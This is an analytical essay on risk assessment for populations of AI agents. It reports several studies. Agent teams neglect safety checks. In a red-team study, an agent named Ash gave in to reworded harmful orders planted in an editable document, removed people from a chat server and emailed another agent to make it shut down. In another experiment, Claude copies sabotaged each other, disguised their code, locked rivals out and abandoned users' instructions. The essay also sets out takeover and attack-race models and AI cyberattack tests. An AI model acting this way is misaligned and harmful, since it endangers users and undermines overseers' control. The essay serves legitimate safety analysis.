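In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how carefully agents act in a task closer to ordinary work. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more money.

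Programs written by teams generally missed more patients than programs written by single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave on one task from how it behaved on another.

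To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the job, even when they saw harm that a lone agent would have dealt with. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Once the researchers allowed for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, and even that could be due to chance. Because the researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, the 84% is weaker evidence of a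 cause than it looks.

The sepsis result shows a general decline in care, and the missing check fits the best-shot rule better than the weakest-link rule. A single agent that ran the program and fixed it would have protected the patients, and Hirshleifer expected the most free riding in that situation. The parallel is loose, because the agents were keeping to narrow assignments and had nothing of their own to save by skipping the check.

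The results of the remedies fit this reading. Srinivasan and colleagues told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the gap remained. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked much better on the sepsis task but did little on the news task. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. If the least careful programmer had set the limit on the system's safety, one diligent colleague could have helped only by redoing that programmer's work, which the lead was allowed to do.

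*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total, while teams whose agents could message each other completed 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

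Larger teams also had a larger share of idle members. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The value of finished jobs adds up across users, so this is also a general decline rather than a case where one idle agent limits everyone to its own level. With an extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

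In another group of scenarios, one agent did decide for everyone. Personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and any of them could place the order. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received a message about the request, but the message had reached its working context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. This resembles a unilateral act more than a weakest link, because the hastiest agent committed the others.

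Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and found that letting only a lead agent place the order did no better than a plain rerun. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages worked better. With Opus 5, 73% of the failed episodes then succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. With Sonnet 5, 62% succeeded, compared with 30%.

### How far one failure spreads

The weakest-link rule applies only if one agent's failure reaches the others. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, then added harmful orders to it. Ash refused about half the time at first, but gave in once the researcher reworded the orders.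 It removed people from the chat server and sent another agent emails meant to make it shut down. It also shared the document's link with a fellow agent without being told to. One gullible agent could expose the others to harmful orders in this way, although receiving the link does not make an agent obey the document.

Caution spread between agents as well. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. An attacker who needed only one of them to comply would have succeeded. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like a trick, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this new policy in Mira's memory files, so the policy may not have lasted.

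In another case, an email claimed that an impostor had taken over the accounts of the two agents' owner. Both agents rejected the claim after checking with the owner's chat account, which the impostor supposedly controlled. Their agreement made them more confident but no safer. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that such things happen, but not how often.

For an assessor, the missing number is the chance $q$ that a breach of one agent spreads to another. Suppose that intruders have a 20%, 10% and 1% chance of breaking directly into three developers' systems in a year, and that these events are independent. Counting only direct spread, the most careful developer's total risk is

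$$1 - (1 - 0.01)(1 - 0.2q)(1 - 0.1q).$$

If every breach spreads, this comes to 29%, which is higher than the least careful developer's own 20% because intruders can also get in through the second developer. If one breach in ten spreads, it is about 4%. An assessor could estimate $q$ by deliberately making one agent careless in a test copy of the network and recording how often this harms the others. Srinivasan et al. and Paliskara et al. compared whole teams, so their results do not provide an estimate of $q$.

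The least careful agent may account for less of the danger than the weakest-link rule implies, even when every breach spreads, because small risks add up for breaches as they do for drastic acts. Suppose one agent has a 20% yearly chance of a breach and two others have 1% each. Bringing the worst agent up to the others' standard cuts the yearly chance of at least one breach from 22% to 3%. With 49 others at 1% each, the same improvement cuts it only from 51% to 39%. The strict weakest-link rule fits an intruder who studies the whole network and attacks its worst-defended member. If many intruders each try whichever agent they come across, a large network also has to improve the security of its ordinary members.

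## Estimating how much harm one agent can do when power is divided

If a thousand agents share the world's computers, money and weapons equally, each has 0.1% of the total, and none can seize everything because it would have to defeat the other 999. Dividing resources this way does not prevent harmful acts that need few resources, such as releasing a dangerous file. An assessor therefore has to work out how the harm an agent can do depends on its share.

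### The case for dividing power

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend fragmentation in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They compare a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligent AI system defeats all its rivals, with a multipolar outcome, in which many such systems go on competing and cooperating. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system takes over, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would share those values, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this gives people a better chance of surviving. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

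Their conclusion is tentative. It depends on lasting conflict between the systems being rare, because people could die as bystanders in a long war. If such conflict is likely enough, they accept that people might be safer gambling on the values of a single system.

The argument also depends on the goals of the other 90%. If the hostile systems all have different goals, the friendly 10% are useful allies for any of them and can bargain on humanity's behalf. If the hostile systems share an interest in taking resources from people, they outnumber humanity's allies nine to one. Copies of the same model are more likely to share such an interest than systems with different origins.

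Fragmentation also gives people more than one attempt at building agents with good values. If one agent among many turns out to have bad values, its developers can learn from the failure and build the next one differently, but a single agent in control of everything could prevent anyone from correcting it. However, competition may wear down good values over time, since an agent that spends effort helping people can lose ground to one that spends all its effort on growth.

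Power also has to stay divided. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the leading system needs time $AT$ to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later, by a lag $LT$, and needs time $DT$ to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

$$AT < LT + DT.$$

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to attack, and its rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend. The rival is safe on day 18, well before the attack. With these averages and some uncertainty about each, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3% by the paper's estimate. If the rival is instead 60 days behind, and the attack takes 6 days and the defence 3, the leader is almost certain to win.

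This rule favours the attacker, because the defender has to make up for its late start as well as prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give provisional reasons to expect that defence will take longer than attack and that the lag will be longer than the attack time. Either would be enough for the leader to win, so on their model the outcome they consider safer may be hard to reach.

Adding agents makes it easier to reach, because the leader must beat every rival in time. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of being ready, the leader's chance of beating them all is 80% with one rival, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty. If all the rivals run the same software with the same flaw, the chance stays at 80% however many there are. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to hold back, because a rival could strike while the agent is still preparing its own attack.

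Coalitions can hold back a leader too. If one agent has 25% of all resources and five others have 15% each, the leader is stronger than any one of them but weaker than any two combined. Even so, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend more AGI projects. Each new project makes it harder for people to agree not to build dangerous systems, and harder to find and disable any that someone builds anyway.

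### Acts that need little power

In the race model, an attacker succeeds only by disabling its rivals for good. An agent that only wants to destroy something, or that causes destruction by mistake, may need far less power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

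Governments might have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have discovered it too. They could have banned glass or batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who simply wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. He calls people who would wreck civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual". Even if only one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them.

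In that world, dividing power equally would not have protected anyone, because an ordinary person's share was already enough to destroy a city. Bostrom then varies the case to separate how easy an act is from how much it destroys. In one version, five semi-skilled people need a year to build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive. In another, five such people spend a year making a disease that could kill billions after a single release, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The second group can do far more harm than the first with the same share of the world's resources.

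These technologies are hypothetical, so they show that dividing power can fail to protect people, but not how likely it is to fail. Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology could be discovered, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none could.

Herd raises a different problem in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay about AGIs that reliably follow their owners' orders. Once many people own AGIs, one owner may tell theirs to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to improve its intelligence and weapons until it can defeat everyone else. The first to attack probably wins, so each owner has a reason to attack before the others do. The share of power an agent held when the others last checked would then be a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

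The argument depends on how much faster the hidden agent grows than everyone else. Suppose it begins with 0.1% of all resources, and the other 999 agents double theirs every year. If the hidden agent doubles its own every month, it becomes as large as all the others combined after about eleven months. If it doubles every six months, this takes about ten years, and if it grows no faster than the others, it never catches up. Ten years of secret growth is much less plausible than eleven months, because factories need energy, materials and space.

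Herd thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, and notes that the world has so far survived nine nuclear-armed states. He doubts that this could last indefinitely, or that it would work at all with a large and growing number of owners. His view is therefore closer to the fragmentation case than it first appears, because a few equal powers may be stable, but each new one adds another that might attack first.

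### A model of share and harm

A simple model, invented here for illustration, makes it possible to compare these arguments. Each of $N$ agents has an equal share, $1/N$, of all power. In a given period, each carries out a harmful act with probability $p$. The harm done by an agent with share $s$ is $s^a$, where 1 stands for total destruction, and the exponent $a$ describes how strongly harm depends on share. Expected harm is then

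$$N \times p \times \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^a = pN^{1-a}.$$

A single agent with all the power would do total harm with probability $p$, so its expected harm is $p$. Dividing power among $N$ agents multiplies expected harm by $N^{1-a}$, which reduces it when $a$ is above 1 and increases it when $a$ is below 1.

The table uses $p = 0.1\%$, so the expected harm from one agent in control of everything would be 0.1%. With a thousand agents, an average of one would act.

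| Exponent $a$ | Harm from one act | Expected harm with 1,000 agents | Compared with one agent holding everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one millionth of the total | one millionth | 1,000 times lower |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | the same |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | about 3% | about 32 times higher |
| 0 | 100% | 63% | about 630 times higher |

The last row needs a different calculation because total destruction can happen only once. At $a = 0$, any single act does total harm, so the figure is the chance that at least one agent acts, $1 - (1-p)^N$.

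The fragmentation argument applies to the first row, where an agent with a thousandth of the power can do only a millionth of the harm. The disease in Bostrom's example belongs in the last row. His example of an easily made nuclear weapon falls in between, because one bomb destroys one city and the danger comes from the number of people who would use one.

When $a$ is exactly 1, the expected harm is the same whether or not power is divided, but division makes complete destruction less likely. A single agent has a 0.1% chance of destroying everything. A thousand independent agents will probably cause at least one accident, but each accident destroys only a thousandth of the total, and people can recover from that and take precautions. Someone who cares most about avoiding complete destruction would therefore choose the thousand agents.

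The model assumes that agents act separately. If ten of the thousand agents pool their resources and $a$ is 2, they can do a hundred times as much harm as one agent, or ten times as much as the ten could do separately. The example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also depends on this assumption. Among a thousand systems, 900 hostile ones acting separately at $a = 2$ would do about 0.09% of the possible harm. If they combined, they would hold 90% of all power and could do 81% of the possible harm.

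Real shares are also unequal. At $a = 2$, expected harm is $p$ times the sum of the squared shares. Competition authorities call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration. If one agent has 10% of all power and 999 others divide the rest equally, the large agent accounts for over 90% of the expected harm. Treating all thousand agents as equals would underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about eleven.

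Competition between agents might also raise $p$. At $a = 2$, a thousand agents would still be safer than one even if $p$ increased greatly. At $a = 1.2$, dividing power among a thousand agents cuts expected harm only to a quarter, so the benefit would disappear if competition made each agent four times as likely to act.

#### Minimum shares

Some catastrophes may require a certain level of power. Suppose that an agent needs at least 1% of all resources to cause one, and that any agent with that much can. With fifty equal agents, each has 2%, and the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 4.9%. With a hundred, each has exactly 1%, and the chance is 9.5%. With 101, each has slightly less than 1%, so the chance that any of them causes a catastrophe alone is zero.

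Dividing power therefore increases this risk until the shares become too small, after which the risk disappears. A world with fifty powerful agents could be more dangerous than a world with one or a thousand. With a thousand agents, ten would have to act together. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more try in the same period is about one in nine million. If they are copies that always make the same decision, it is one in a thousand.

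#### Relative share and absolute reach

The minimum share of resources needed to cause a catastrophe protects people only if it stays the same. Nature and technology determine how much skill, equipment and computing power it takes to make a disease or break into a power grid, and that amount doesn't depend on how much everyone else has. If causing a catastrophe requires 1% of today's total resources, a thousand agents with 0.1% each are all too weak to cause one. If everyone's resources then grow tenfold, each agent still has 0.1% of the total, but that is now equal to 1% of today's total. The chance that at least one agent causes a catastrophe rises from zero to 63%.

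If computing capacity for agents kept growing at the 4.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates, it would increase tenfold in about eighteen months. But computing capacity is only one part of reach, and defences can also improve. If the power grid's defences become ten times more effective over the same period, the minimum needed to do harm rises along with everyone's resources, and the agents stay harmless. An assessor who tracks only each agent's share of resources could not tell whether defences had improved.

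### What sets the exponent

The exponent $a$ describes how damage changes as the attacker's resources grow. The offence-defence balance affects $a$ but is a different quantity. If breaking into any company costs $200 and preventing it costs $1 million, the balance strongly favours offence. But if each further break-in costs another $200, the damage is proportional to spending, so $a$ is 1.

#### Cyberattacks

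An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to explain why offence has the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw, the two flaws are probably different, so the attacker gets in. With enough investment, the defender can find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may pass to defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this idea from Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 work on how the balance between offence and defence changes with scale.

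Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw. If that chance is 50%, the attacker is practically certain to find at least one that the defender has missed. At 99% the attacker still succeeds 63% of the time, and at 99.9% about 10% of the time. Equal improvements in both sides' tools can therefore help the defender, but only once the defender finds almost every flaw.

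There are signs of such a search. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the operating system's core in a month. Organisations that are slow to install these updates remain exposed to flaws that the updates have made public.

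Defenders also find it harder to let AI act freely. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defending agent often cannot tell whether it has succeeded (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad defensive change can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each change.

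The damage from breaking into separate organisations grows roughly in proportion to their number, so $a$ is near 1. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that everyone runs can reach all of its users with little more effort than reaching one, so $a$ is much closer to 0 for such attacks.

#### Biological attacks

A contagious disease spreads without further effort by whoever released it. If each round of infection doubles the number of new cases, one case leads to about a billion new cases in the thirtieth round. An outbreak that starts with a hundred cases reaches that number less than seven rounds sooner. An attacker with a hundred times the resources therefore gains very little, and $a$ is close to 0 until immunity or a public response slows the spread.

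That first release is the hard part because it takes biological knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. Biological attacks therefore require a minimum level of ability, but above that minimum the exponent is near 0. Having more agents is safer only while each of them remains below the minimum, and AI help with biology could bring many of them above it at once. Defenders can work openly and share results while an attacker has to hide, but a vaccine that arrives after the thirtieth round is too late for most people.

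#### Physical conflict

The economics of conflict offers one way to derive the exponent for conquest. A common assumption is that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' resources raised to a power $m$. If one agent out of a thousand equals fights all the others together, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 999^m},$$

which is 0.1% at $m = 1$ and about one in a million at $m = 2$. These are the same figures as in the first two rows of the table, so for an attempt to seize everything, $a$ is roughly $m$. Fragmentation works well here as long as the others really do fight together.

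Destruction is easier than conquest. Herd notes that it is harder to stop an explosion than to set one off by surprise. His examples include drone attacks on data centres and fake messages that trick governments into launching nuclear missiles. An agent that sends fake messages needs very little force of its own, because it uses weapons that somebody else has built. Acquiring nuclear weapons takes a lot of resources, and Bostrom notes that no group other than a state is believed ever to have had one. But a small nuclear power can do harm far out of proportion to its wealth.

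An attacker can also choose its method. In a footnote, Herd cites Eli Tyre's argument that attackers in conflicts between powerful AI systems will tend to select methods that favour attack and that need few resources or are easy to hide. An agent too weak to win a war may still be able to release a disease. Averaging $a$ over cyber, biological and physical attacks will therefore underestimate the danger, because a determined agent will look for the method that does the most damage with the resources it has. This is less of a worry with a mistaken agent, which is not searching for the most destructive option.

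### Cyberattacks in 2026

Recent attacks provide some evidence of what weak agents can do. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said in a post on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

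According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, the tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked, and established good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen. This suggests that AI has mainly let weak attackers try more targets, and that most of the damage falls on organisations with poor security. Such damage adds up target by target, as it does when $a$ is near 1. This interpretation also fits the agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want.

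The finding is weak evidence about stronger agents. The attackers were mostly using cheap models, and good practice that keeps those out could fail against better ones. The NCSC could also report only attacks that somebody had noticed. It described the current tools as noisy, and so easy to detect, and warned that later ones might be quieter.

A test published a week later showed that it can. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks by three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. AISI gave the network much stronger security than those in its earlier tests and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. In April, it had been news that a model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended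 network.

The network had many of the protections that security advisers recommend, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate computer for administrators. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models did their own security research and built tools to get past these protections. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, less than half the $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent with only a small share of the world's wealth could afford such an attack. Most agents would still be unable to carry it out because they lack access to such a model without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

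The test was easier than a real attack in other ways. No human or AI team was watching for intruders, and the testers turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no real users. These conditions make it hard to say how often the same models would succeed against a well-run company.

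NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, says that AI's progress in attacking abilities has changed the risk for all organisations. This is compatible with the NCSC's advice from the week before. Good practice prevents most attacks by the agents that criminals commonly use now, but criminals may soon have agents as capable as the two that took over the test network.

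Neither the NCSC's finding nor the AISI test measures $a$. The test shows that a strong agent can take over one network for a few hundred dollars, but not how much more damage it could do with ten times the money. An assessor could measure $a$ by giving agents different budgets in a simulation of many connected organisations. If a tenfold increase in budget produced ten times the damage, $a$ would be about 1. If it produced only three times as much, $a$ would be about 0.5, and dividing the same budget among more agents would increase the expected harm.

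## Judging whether other agents can deter, stop or undo the act

An agent that could do great harm may hold back because it expects other agents to punish it. Other agents may also be able to stop it partway or repair the damage. An assessor who ignores these responses will overestimate the danger from many agents. But the responses fail against some agents and can make others more dangerous.

### Deterrence

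Suppose that an agent gains 1 from an attack if nobody detects it and loses 20 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is $q$, the attack is worth on average

$$(1-q) \times 1 - q \times 20 = 1 - 21q.$$

The agent's expected payoff from attacking is negative once $q$, its chance of being caught, exceeds $G/(G+L)$, where $G$ is its gain if it gets away with the attack and $L$ is its loss if caught. If the loss is 20 times the gain, this threshold is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so the others can deter the agent even if they would miss 19 attacks in every 20.

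Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* applies deterrence to cryptography. Their "covert adversary" takes part in a shared computation and will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Making cheating impossible takes a lot of computation, so their protocols instead guarantee that honest participants detect any attempt with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. The version that needs the least computation catches half of all attempts and takes about twice the work of a protocol that relies on everyone following the rules.

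Naci Cankaya extended the argument to whole societies in a 2026 essay. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage*, many powers can coexist without a single enforcer if each expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. That depends on how likely the others are to catch an attacker, what happens to it once caught, and whether they can stop it before it benefits.

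Stopping the agent in time matters most when the gain is large. Suppose the agent gains 30 instead of 1. If detection cancels the gain, a detection rate above 60% still deters it. But an agent that publishes a dangerous file keeps the gain even if it is caught, so a certain penalty of 20 would still leave it 10 ahead.

Quick acts are also harder to stop. Suppose others notice an act in progress at a constant rate, after ten hours on average, and can stop it at once. They would stop a ten-minute upload 1.7% of the time and a fifteen-hour attack on a company network 78% of the time. Fifteen hours is about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for such an attack in AISI's test. With the original gain of 1 and loss of 20, they would deter the attack but not the upload if neither could be traced afterwards. Needing accomplices also makes an attack riskier. If each of ten participants has a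 1% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure is 9.6%, twice the threshold.

Herd doubts that any of this would hold for superintelligent systems. He points out that the argument assumes others can survive an attack and punish the attacker, and that they have only a limited area to monitor. A superintelligent system would not need accomplices. It could move some of its resources underground or into space, build strength there and attack with weapons nobody had seen. An owner who cared only about surviving would have little to fear from retaliation that could not reach those resources. Herd allows that deterrence might work for a while among less capable AGIs, perhaps for longer if they agreed to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

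Hiding lowers both $q$ and $L$ in the formula, and the gain may be very large. An agent that stands to gain 1,000 and lose 20 holds back only if it thinks the chance that others will detect and stop it is above 98%.

### Finding out who did it

To deter an agent, the others also have to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers. The defender sees only an unreliable signal of whether an attack took place and who launched it, and is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent party.

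In this model, false alarms weaken deterrence even when the defender retaliates often, because an attacker compares its chance of facing retaliation if it attacks with its chance if it does nothing. Suppose retaliation reduces an agent's payoff by 20, and the agent has a 30% chance of suffering it after an attack and a 27% chance if it stays peaceful. Attacking adds only three percentage points to the risk, which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.6 on average, so it will attack for a gain of 1.

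Doubt about who is responsible also means that one agent's aggression can encourage unrelated agents to attack. Suppose that ten agents are equally likely to attack and that the evidence never favours one suspect over another. After an attack, the defender gives each agent a 10% chance of being guilty. If one agent becomes eleven times as likely to attack as each of the others, its chance of being guilty rises to 55%, and each of the others' falls to 5%. The other nine can now attack at less risk. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. A reckless agent can therefore make a whole population more dangerous without doing anything drastic itself, because it draws suspicion away from the others.

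States already use this kind of cover. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. Governments can also act on a mistaken attribution before anyone corrects it. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for breaking into military networks, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

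Better detection can weaken deterrence. If a new alarm detects more attacks without identifying who launched them, each alarm may be weaker evidence against any one suspect, and the defender may retaliate less. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender that can commit in advance should direct its extra threats at the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. AI agents could be harder to tell apart than states, since copies of one model are likely to leave similar traces.

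### Agents that punishment does not deter

Aumann and Lindell state that their protocols do not prevent cheating. An adversary that doesn't mind being caught can still cheat and may well succeed. For an agent indifferent to punishment, $L$ is zero and the threshold is 100%. ChaosGPT was such an agent, although the person who gave it its orders could still have feared prison. The people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" cannot be deterred either.

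Deterrence also fails with a well-meaning agent that has misjudged the act, because such an agent expects approval. If it believes that publishing a file will save lives, it has no reason to hide, and a higher chance of detection may only make it surer of getting credit. The editor of *The Progressive* meant to publish the article openly, so a higher chance of being identified would have deterred no one, but a court order held the article back for six months.

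A reckless agent that wants a profit is the easiest to deter, because it cares about its own losses even if it ignores everyone else's. For example, someone selling stolen model weights may know how dangerous they are and not care, but still fear a fine.

An assessor should therefore not lower the estimated risk for the whole population just because most of its members respond to threats. In the earlier example of 999 careful agents and one reckless one, threats that deter only the careful agents cut the yearly risk from 1.1% to 1%.

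### Counteracting the act

When threats fail to prevent an act, others may still be able to reverse its effects. If one nation cools the planet too much, for example, others could release particles that absorb sunlight and warm it again. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested how this might work with 144 students in Bologna in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020). The students played in teams of two, because teams tend to decide more rationally than individuals, and the instructions never mentioned the climate.

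In each round, every team chose a contribution $g_i$ to a shared total $G$. Each team had an ideal total $G_i^*$ of 2, 6 or 10, and its earnings were

$$150 - 4|g_i| - 10|G - G_i^*|.$$

Moving the total one unit closer to its ideal cost a team 4 and saved it 10, so any team could gain by acting alone. Each team could add up to 15 units to the total in the basic version, and could either add or subtract up to 15 in the other. Everyone played ten rounds in pairs, the first five in the basic version, and then fifteen rounds in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal.

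When teams could only add, the total ended up close to what the free drivers wanted. It averaged 9.8, near the 10 that theory predicted, although the best total for a group of six was 6. The two teams that wanted 10 made 86% of the contributions. Groups earned 82% of the most they could have earned together.

The power to subtract brought the average total down to 5.97, almost exactly the best level. But group earnings fell to 34% of the maximum, and all three kinds of team were worse off.

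| Team's ideal total | Average earnings when teams could only add | Average earnings when they could also subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

Theory had predicted a fall to 67%, with the teams at the two extremes spending as much as they could to cancel each other out. They spent less, but the wasted effort still caused a loss of 22% of the maximum, and missing the target caused a further loss of 44%. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or lower in about 23% and 15 or higher in about 16%, but these misses offset each other, so the average was nearly 6.

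Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams avoided extreme choices, hoping to prevent escalation, which made the total hard to predict. In the basic version, only the two teams that wanted the most had much reason to contribute. Once teams could subtract, all six had a reason to act, and each had to guess what five others would do. If every team's choice varies independently and by the same amount, the total of five choices varies about 2.2 times as much as a single choice. Pairs lost only 8% of the maximum by missing the target, though they wasted more effort cancelling each other out. Groups of six lost less from misses as teams gained experience, but fifteen rounds did not eliminate the misses.

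These losses came from teams pushing in opposite directions without knowing how hard the others would push. Restoring a deleted file from a backup avoids the problem, because several agents can restore the same version without overshooting. An assessor should therefore give more credit for the ability to restore something exactly than for the ability to push back. Neither ability helps once thousands of people have copied a dangerous file.

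The teams in Bologna could not talk to one another or make agreements. In theory, when agreements are possible, the power to counteract an act can also lead to cooperation. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, find three possible outcomes when countries can undo each other's cooling. Countries may escalate, which leaves them worse off overall. They may agree not to intervene in the climate at all, which can be better or worse overall because they also give up the benefits of cooling. Or they may cool the planet jointly, which makes them better off. The free driver has a reason to negotiate because it would lose from an escalation too. The outcome depends on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are.

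Finus and Furini (2022) call these scenarios "a bit far-fetched". Some evidence also suggests that agreement is harder to reach than theory predicts. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues let players in a similar game pay each other to hold back. In theory, the payments should have solved the problem, but they helped only modestly, especially in larger groups. A structured framework for agreements worked better than separate deals between pairs.

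### AI agents with incompatible instructions

AI agents have had a comparable fight over shared software. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models and gave the agents four hours per run.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and some disguised their code as another agent's, as attackers do in the model by Baliga and colleagues. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. Either one agent won by forcibly locking the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or time ran out before the conflict ended.

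With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that made peace had worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They often left apologies in the shared files, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to intervene. The students in Bologna had no way to send such messages, which may partly explain why they did so much worse.

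Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly and are not necessarily better at coordinating. An agent that can lock out a reckless agent can just as easily lock out a careful one, so a single agent can misuse the power to stop others. The other agents then depend on that agent changing its mind.

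Several truces with Mythos 5 were contests to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust, a language known for its speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions, which ended the conflict without any person choosing the winner.

These agents were copies of one model, and their goals clashed only by accident. Agents from different developers may find it harder to recognise each other's intentions, and an agent determined to cause harm has no reason to accept a truce. The experiment is therefore better evidence about honest misunderstandings than about the most reckless agent in a population.

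### Striking first

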